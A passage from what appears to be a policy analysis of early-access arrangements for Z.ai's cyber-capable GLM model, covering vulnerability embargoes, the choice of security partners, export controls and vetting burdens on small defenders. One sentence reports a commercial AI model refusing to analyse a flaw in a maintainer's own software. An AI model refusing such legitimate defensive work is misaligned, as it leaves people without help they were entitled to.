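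Fixes for some of the embargoed flaws may already have been in progress, so 2% probably understates the progress. But if Z.ai had wanted the delay mainly for repairs, it could have tied the release to the register, for instance by waiting until the makers had fixed most of the 1,097 flaws rated critical or high.

A single period of early access for "security partners" may serve neither learning about a model nor repairing software well, because the two require different people and different lengths of time. To learn about the model, a developer needs a few skilled attackers with access to the weights for a few weeks. Software repairs require many maintainers working for months, but they can use the model through an API, without the weights.

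### Who gets early access

Whoever chooses the partners also chooses whose software gets checked first. ChinaTechNews names two Chinese universities and several Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as Z.ai's collaborators. They found flaws in Android, Windows and macOS, which American companies make. One company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of the findings in Z.ai's register. These groups may well have handled the flaws responsibly, but foreign software makers have to trust testers they didn't choose. People outside the United States can raise much the same concern about Project Glasswing, for which Anthropic picked the defenders.

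Access rules can exclude people outright by nationality. In June 2026, US export controls limited Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to citizens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. A hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio, and attackers will probably get an open model at the same time as both hospitals.

Vetting is also slow and tends to favour large organisations with a security team and a lawyer. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 during its break-in, and Cornelißen mentions an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. Neither could reasonably have been expected to apply for special access in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable cyber models. The temporary limits look better on this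 point because they delayed ordinary defenders by two weeks, whereas a lasting requirement keeps out anyone who can't or won't register.

The objection is weaker where defenders can use a model without having its weights. Z.ai launched a programme in August that lets open-source maintainers have a GLM model scan their public code for bugs. Maintainers need to prove only that the project is theirs, which is much easier to check than whether a stranger can be trusted with a tool that can attack other people's code. The programme doesn't help a company with private code that it can't send to an outside server, and the public weights may be the first version such a company can use.
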